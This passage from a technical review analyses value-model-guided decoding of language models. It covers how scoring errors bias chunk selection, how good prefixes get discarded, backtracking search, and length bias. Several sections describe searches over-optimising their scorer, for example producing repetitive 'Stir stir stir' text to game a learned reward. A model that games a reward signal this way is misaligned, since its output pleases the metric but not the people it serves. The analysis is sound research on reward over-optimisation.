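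| Scorer | Correlation across prompts | Correlation for one prompt | Correct order for one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the answer completely | 0.71 | None | 50% |
| Perfect, 25% written | 0.79 | 0.50 | 67% |
| Perfect, 50% written | 0.87 | 0.71 | 75% |
| Perfect, 75% written | 0.94 | 0.87 | 83% |

A scorer that is useless for search would thus have a correlation of 0.71. *InCo-DPO* reports 0.81, which is about what a perfect scorer would achieve after a quarter of the text. At that point, a perfect scorer would correctly order two answers to the same prompt only 67% of the time. The experiment had five answers for each prompt, so the correlation within prompts could have been calculated from the same data.

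Answers that are almost complete add to the problem. In the test by Quamar and colleagues, answers had at most 128 tokens and the third chunk ended at token 96, so any answer that had finished by then had the same partial and final score. If half of the answers had finished and the other assumptions in the table hold, a perfect scorer's correlation would be 0.97, which matches the reported figure. The same assumptions give 0.79 after the first chunk, well above the 0.51 they measured, so the reward model may have been rather poor at judging openings. With one answer for each of the 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the measured 0.51 would run from about 0.27 to 0.69.

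A scorer's correlation with the final reward can rise even as choosing between candidates gets harder. As an answer grows, more of its final reward is already settled, and a scorer that measures this part correctly will correlate highly with the final reward. But the settled part is the same for every candidate that continues the same prefix, so it can't help the search choose between them. The search has to rely on the differences between the new chunks, and the drop of more than 75% in score variance described earlier shows that these differences shrink.

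Suppose the total variance falls from 1 at the first chunk to 0.25 at the fourth, and scoring errors contribute 0.1 to both figures. The errors' share of the variance then rises from 10% to 40%. The correlation between the scores and the candidates' true values drops from 0.95 to 0.77, even as the correlation with the final reward approaches 1.

### How early preferences become visible

The Gaussian model spreads the reward evenly over the text, but real preferences often show much earlier. Qi and colleagues call this a shallow preference signal. In one test, they trained separate reward models for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness on UltraFeedback answers cut to a fraction of their length. The table gives the average test accuracy. The last column shows the accuracy the Gaussian model predicts for a perfect scorer if label noise limits accuracy on complete answers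 to 88%.

| Share of the answer kept | Measured accuracy | Prediction with evenly spread rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| 50% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| 40% | 86.8% | 70.0% |
| 30% | 85.3% | 67.0% |
| 20% | 79.0% | 63.7% |
| 10% | 70.5% | 59.5% |

The measured figures are far above the prediction. This comparison assumes that Qi and colleagues shortened the test answers as well as the training answers, which the caption to their results indicates but the main text doesn't mention. If they did, 30% of an answer is enough to predict the preference almost as well as the whole answer. The start of an answer was least informative about truthfulness, where accuracy fell from 85% on complete answers to 64% on the first tenth. This makes sense because a false claim can appear anywhere in an answer.

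The obvious explanation is that the parts of an answer are not independent. UltraFeedback's answers come from language models of different sizes and families, and a strong model usually writes well from start to finish. A scorer that can recognize a strong model from the first sentence can therefore predict the quality of the rest. Suppose half of the variance in the difference between two answers comes from which models wrote them, and a scorer can tell this from the opening. A perfect scorer would then pick the better answer 77% of the time after reading a tenth of the text, compared with 60% for two answers by the same model. In a search, one base model writes all the candidates, so this advantage disappears. High accuracy on the openings of preference pairs therefore overstates how well a scorer will choose between chunks.

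The early signal also appears in text written by people, so it is not an artefact of language models producing text one token at a time. Qi and colleagues repeated the reward-model experiment with SHP, a dataset of answers written and rated by people. On RewardBench, models trained on complete answers scored 70.1%, compared with 70.6% for models trained on the first half of each answer and 67.1% for those trained on the first quarter.

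However, the RewardBench tests score complete answers, so they show that a model can learn people's preferences from the openings of answers, but not that it can predict how an unfinished answer will turn out. Large changes in opposite directions can also partly cancel out in the overall scores. With the Skywork dataset, training on the first 40% of each answer left overall accuracy almost unchanged, but accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4% while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. For someone who wants to steer a chat model, the drop in chat accuracy matters more than the overall result. With the RLHFlow dataset, training on the first half raised the overall score by six points, almost all of it from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%.

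Better evidence comes from experiments that change the opening and let a model write the rest. *InCo-DPO* takes the first few tokens of an answer from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and has a smaller model continue. Fewer than ten tokens from the larger model were enough to raise the reward of the finished answer significantly. Part of the increase may come from sampling the continuation at a lower temperature, which makes word choice less random. Qi and colleagues used a model fine-tuned with DPO for the first tokens and its predecessor for the rest. This gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than mixing the two models' probabilities throughout the answer. In both cases, the opening affects what follows, which gives a value model something to predict.

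This also helps with the dispute over ordinary reward models. As described earlier, Nikulkov's penalties raised a reward model's accuracy at the halfway point from 51.1% to 84.7%. Under the Gaussian model, the ceiling would be about 74%, so these preferences, too, must be detectable early in the text. The text up to the halfway point was the same with and without the penalties, so the ordinary model failed because of its training, not because the ending was missing. Nikulkov read the scores at a middle token, so the 51.1% probably understates how well a reward model can score a truncated text as if it were complete. The 60% that Xie and colleagues measured for ordinary reward models at 50 tokens is a fairer estimate for that use. Ordinary reward models are therefore usable on prefixes, particularly at the ends of sentences, but training on prefixes can make them noticeably better.

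None of these measurements compares several chunks that continue the same prefix, as a search does. A direct test would complete each candidate chunk many times with the base model and check whether the scores rank the candidates by their average rewards. Such tests are probably rare because they require generating so much text. If final rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and answers have ten chunks of 30 tokens, measuring the value of one first chunk to within a standard error of 0.1 takes about 90 completions, or 24,000 tokens.

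## What scoring errors do during search

A value model can be right on average and still lead a search to the wrong chunks, because the search acts only on the highest scores. A chunk can get the highest of K scores because it is good or because the model overrated it, and usually both contribute. The chosen chunks' scores are therefore mostly too high, even if the errors are random across all candidates.

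### How selection turns random error into bias

Suppose K chunks continue the same prefix. Each has a true value v, measured from the average of what the base model would write there, and the value model gives it the score v + e, where e is an error. Let v and e be independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ_v² and σ_e². The bias then arises in three steps:

1. The errors spread the scores out, so their standard deviation is √(σ_v² + σ_e²), which is larger than that of the true values.
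2. The search takes the highest score. On average, the highest of K draws is m_K standard deviations above the mean, where m_K is about 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16.
3. On average, only a share σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²) of a high score is true value. The rest is error.

Multiplying these together gives

true gain = m_K · σ_v² / √(σ_v² + σ_e²),

overestimate = m_K · σ_e² / √(σ_v² + σ_e²).

If values and errors both have a variance of 1, half of the winner's lead is error:

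| | K = 4 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the chosen chunk | 1.46 | 2.50 |
| True gain | 0.73 | 1.25 |
| Overestimate | 0.73 | 1.25 |
| True gain with a perfect scorer | 1.03 | 1.77 |

Choosing candidates by score still helps the search, but less than the scores suggest. With scores this noisy, choosing among eight or nine candidates helps about as much as choosing among four with perfect scores.

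Halving every score would remove the overestimate in this example. Regression has a similar effect on text like its training data, because it learns average rewards. But rescaling doesn't change the ranking, so the search picks the same chunk and gains the same 0.73.

Rescaling also fails if the errors are larger for some candidates than for others. Suppose four chunks are equally good, and the value model scores three of them exactly and the fourth with a random error. The fourth is then selected half the time instead of a quarter. The search therefore favours chunks that the value model scores less accurately.

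### When more candidates make the answer worse

With normally distributed errors, adding candidates never lowers quality, because the true gain grows with m_K. But if a few candidates have very large errors, quality can fall as more candidates are added. Suppose 1% of the base model's chunks are traps, which score higher than anything else but have a true value of −2. The other 99% behave as in the table above.

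| Candidates | Chance of at least one trap | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.77 |
| 64 | 47% | −0.08 |

The gain rises at first and then disappears. Repeating the choice has a similar effect. Ten rounds with four candidates each produce 40 chunks, with a 33% chance that at least one is a trap.

The CARDS experiments contain a possible example, but the evidence is weak because two of the results are hard to reconcile. In the CARDS acceptance rule, a smaller β means less tolerance for rewards below the target. With a target of 8.5, Li and colleagues got an average final reward of 8.71 at β = 0.7 but only 7.85 at β = 0.1, although the stricter setting took 1,805 passes through the base model per answer instead of 744. Targets of 8.0 and 9.0 gave the same pattern. Li and colleagues used the same reward model to accept chunks and to score final answers, so its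 scores for prefixes must have predicted its later scores poorly. However, a separate test in the same paper used a hard threshold, the strictest setting possible, and reached 9.01.

### Losing good prefixes for good

If the value model overrates a bad prefix, the search wastes some computation but may recover later. If it underrates the only good prefix and the search discards that prefix, no later score can correct the mistake, because the search can't return to a prefix it has discarded.

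Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse this for problems with right and wrong answers. They call a prefix viable if it can still lead to the right answer. A search that keeps one prefix fails at a step if any non-viable candidate scores higher than every viable one. For any cutoff c, this is certain to happen if no viable candidate has an error above c and at least one non-viable candidate has an error above c + Γ, where Γ is the largest true lead of a viable candidate over a non-viable one. With n viable candidates, m non-viable ones and normal errors of standard deviation σ, the probability of failure is therefore at least

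Φ(c/σ)ⁿ · [ 1 − Φ((Γ + c)/σ)ᵐ ],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If one viable candidate's true value is one error standard deviation above all the others, a search that keeps only the highest-scoring candidate discards the viable one 45% of the time when there are four candidates and 74% of the time when there are 16, still with only one viable. (The formula's lower bound for the second case is only 49%.) If the search keeps the four highest-scoring of the 16, the figure falls to 39%, because four non-viable candidates must now outrank the viable one. Joo and Klabjan point out that a wider beam reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Even a small risk adds up over many rounds. A search with a 5% chance of losing its last good prefix in each round still has one after ten rounds 60% of the time, and after twenty rounds 36% of the time.

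Yu, Li and Wang (2025) report the clearest measurements in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained value models to predict whether a partial solution would end in the right answer, then used them in beam search with eight candidates per surviving prefix. They compared this with repeated sampling, which writes the same number of final answers independently, and counted a problem as solved if at least one final answer was right. The table shows the search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, on competition problems with DeepSeekMath 7B.

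| Difficulty | 1 final answer | 32 final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The search helps when it returns one answer but hurts when it returns 32, especially on hard or unfamiliar problems. Process reward models showed the same reversal, with larger losses. When Yu and colleagues kept eight prefixes and increased only the number of candidates, results did not improve and sometimes got worse. As the number of candidates in the first round grew to 256, more problems had a viable prefix among them, but the value model's success at picking one barely rose, levelled off or fell.

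The comparison with 32 independent answers puts the search at a disadvantage in one respect, because prefixes in a beam often share most of their text. Independent answers are all different, so they are more likely to include a right one, though someone who needs a single answer would still have to find it among the 32. However, the search sampled eight times as many candidates as it kept, so it did worse despite generating more text.

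Yu and colleagues attribute 77% to 89% of the search's failures to discarding every viable prefix, and the rest to never generating one. The first figure probably overstates the share of real scoring mistakes, because they counted a prefix as viable if even one of its sampled completions (4 or 16, depending on the dataset) was right. With 16 samples, a prefix that leads to a right answer only 5% of the time has a 56% chance of being counted as viable, yet discarding it may well be the right decision.

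Joo and Klabjan tested a remedy that needs no retraining. Similar prefixes tend to share scoring errors, so their method, maximin search, keeps a set of high-scoring prefixes that differ from one another. If the value model overrates one line of reasoning, the set still contains others. The method improved on ordinary search with process reward models by 17% to 35% on average, and it beat all the baselines in 14 of 16 settings. Yu and colleagues also found some benefit from two simple methods that rely less on the scorer.

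### How errors build up, and backtracking

Scoring errors add up over several rounds if they stay with the text. In the earlier example, a ten-chunk answer has a total standard deviation of 1, each round has four candidates, and scoring errors vary as much as the true differences between chunks. The search gains 2.3, compared with 3.3 for a perfect scorer. If the value model makes a fresh error in each round, it overrates the finished text by only about 0.2. But if the errors persist, for example because the model overrates a confident tone, they add up to 2.3, and the final score shows twice the real gain.

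Rohatgi and colleagues show how small, persistent errors distort sampling. In their example, a base model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* equally often, and a string earns a reward of 1 if it contains no *c*. The value model is exact, except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, the steered model writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This is hard to notice in 100 letters, but in 10,000 letters the expected number of *a*'s is almost five standard deviations too high. The distance from the correct distribution grows at least in proportion to ε√H, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a constant level. Every string still earns the full reward, so the error only skews the balance of letters.

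In the second example, the reward is the share of 1s in a string of binary digits, and the value model gives each prefix the correct score for that prefix without its last digit. The score is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it gives no guidance because both possible next digits get the same score. The same would happen in blockwise best-of-K if a chunk's flaw became visible only in the next chunk. Chunk-level beam search would handle this better because it could still drop the flawed prefix one round later.

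Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a bound on the mean squared error of the soft value is not enough on its own for any efficient algorithm to guarantee good samples. Implicit value scores avoid compounding errors because they are exact values for some reward, even if it is the wrong one. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this as one reason explicit scores do worse on single tokens.

Their remedy, VGB, lets the search go back. It treats the possible texts as a tree and walks through it at random. From the current prefix, it can add a token or chunk, or erase the last one. In this method the value V is the average of exp(λ · r) over the base model's completions, so it is always positive. The walk chooses among its moves with these weights:

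- for each possible continuation, the base model's probability times the V of the longer prefix;
- for erasing the last step, the V of the current prefix.

The walk stays where it is half the time, which the proof requires. If the values are exact, the weights of all the continuations add up to the value of the current prefix, so when the walk moves, it goes back half the time. Suppose instead that the value model gives a prefix 0.6 but gives its continuations only 0.2 on average. When the walk moves, the chance that it goes back is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. The walk therefore tends to back out of a prefix whose continuations score lower on average than the prefix did, so later scores can correct an earlier mistake.

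If every V is within a constant factor of the truth and the final rewards are exact, the complete answers that VGB produces follow the optimal distribution π* as closely as desired. However, the number of steps grows roughly with H³ in the basic version and H² in an improved one, while ordinary generation takes H steps. For a 300-token answer, H² is 90,000 if VGB works token by token and 100 if it works in 30-token chunks. These figures leave out constant factors and the candidates that each step has to sample, but they suggest that backtracking is much more practical with chunks.

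The VGB experiments are small. In one, a language model had to complete strings of matching brackets from a beginning unlike its training data. No setting of blockwise best-of-K beat VGB on both accuracy and variety, even with up to 32 candidates, at which point the two methods made about the same number of calls to the base model. In another, a half-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for Python functions, and VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than sampling without backtracking (an error of 69.8 versus 92.2). Neither experiment used rewards learned from preferences. The nearest evidence for those rewards comes from the tree search by Ding and colleagues, which can also return to earlier branches. It usually beat beam search with the same implicit scores.

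### Text unlike the training data

A value model learns from text that the base model typically writes, but the search selects text that scores unusually well. The stronger this selection is, the further the text moves from the examples on which the value model's errors were small.

*Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, measured the effect by steering summaries with increasing strength. With plain regression, Value Augmented Sampling and ARGS, the reward began to fall once the token-level KL divergence passed 0.4. If that figure is an average per token, the total divergence for a 30-token summary is 12, close to the limit of 10 per answer that Mudgal and colleagues set for their comparisons.

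The same reward model scored these summaries and supplied the training targets, so its disagreements with people can't explain the decline. The value models had stopped predicting the reward they were trained to predict. A value model retrained on steered text did better, reaching a reward of about 3.5 at a KL divergence of 0.8, while the others stayed below 3.2. In dialogue, it held steady between 0.4 and 0.6, where the other methods levelled off or declined.

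Retraining does not fix errors in the reward model itself. Detecting them requires a separate judge, and the judge's ratings can move in the opposite direction from the reward. When Xie and colleagues chose the best of 64 dialogue answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing the ordinary reward model with SP-PRM lowered the average reward from 3.26 to 3.04 but raised the win-or-tie rate from 71.7% to 77.7%, with GPT-4 as the judge.

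Repetition is one sign that a search is exploiting its scorer. Without the reference model that filters its training pairs, SP-PRM produced a recipe for scrambled eggs that ended "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." With the filter, the recipe was normal. This is only one example, but a measure of diversity also fell without the filter, most of all in token-level beam search, from 0.88 to 0.78. The repetition probably occurs because the scorer has learned to reward a word or phrase regardless of context, so each repeat raises the score again and the search keeps choosing it.

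How the training answers are cut also seems to affect diversity. Even with the filter, cutting them at every token instead of at random points lowered diversity from 0.87 to 0.79 in token-level beam search and from 0.87 to 0.82 in chunk-level beam search. Cutting at every token produces nearly identical examples, which probably lead the network to memorize phrases. The recipe came from token-by-token steering. Searching by chunks should protect somewhat against repetition, because the base model has to write the whole chunk before the scorer can choose it, and it rarely writes "stir stir stir" by itself.

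### Length bias

An ordinary reward model's scores tend to rise as an answer grows. Li and colleagues also found that longer complete answers could reach higher rewards. This second effect comes from the reward itself, so even a perfect value model would reproduce it. Fixing it requires changing the reward, for example by adding a length penalty.

CARDS corrects for the rise within an answer through its acceptance target. After t tokens of an answer with a maximum length of n, the target is

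r₀ + t · (r* − r₀) / n,

where r* is the reward it aims for at the end. The starting level r₀ is the average of r* and the reward model's score for the prompt alone. If the prompt scores 2.5 and r* is 8.5, the target starts at 5.5 and reaches 7.0 halfway. It starts fairly high because Li and colleagues consider the early chunks more important.

Random error can lengthen answers even if the scores have no length bias. Suppose one of four candidates is a finished answer with a reward of 1, which the value model scores exactly because nothing remains to predict. The other three are unfinished prefixes with a true value of 0.5 and scoring errors with a standard deviation of 1. At least one of them scores above 1 in 67% of cases, and the search then discards the finished answer. If length bias adds another 0.5 to the unfinished prefixes' scores, this happens in 88% of cases. The search then returns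 an overlong answer, unless it stores finished answers separately.

### Changing the base model

A new base model changes both the text the value model has to score and how an unfinished answer is likely to continue. Rashid and colleagues therefore argue that the value model in Controlled Decoding needs retraining on new samples for every base model, which makes it less portable than a scorer trained on preference data.

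Mudgal and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. When used on larger PaLM 2 models without retraining, their value models roughly matched best-of-N, both for answer length and for helpfulness and harmlessness. On the original model, the value model for helpfulness and harmlessness had fallen short of best-of-N. A value model is unlikely to suit a new base model better than its own, so the difference probably reflects noise in the tests. On the DPO-tuned model, choosing among four candidates for each block worked about as well as choosing among four complete answers.

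These results don't refute Rashid and colleagues' argument, because none of the tests included a value model retrained for the new base model. Liu and colleagues' tests of transfer between Llama models of three sizes didn't include one either. Their jailbreak tests did include matched value models, with mixed results.

Training on preference data doesn't avoid the problem either, because the text in the dataset may be no more like the new base model's output than the old base model's output was. A scorer trained this way needs no retraining only in the sense that it was never fitted to a particular base model.

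A search only needs candidates to be ranked correctly, so an old value model still works if a stronger model finishes every prefix better by the same amount. Reusing the value model is riskier when the new model can make use of openings that the previous model could not, as with a difficult proof, or when it writes in a style missing from the value model's training data. The losses of Yu and colleagues' search on difficulty levels left out of training suggest that a wide search would make the problem of unfamiliar style worse.
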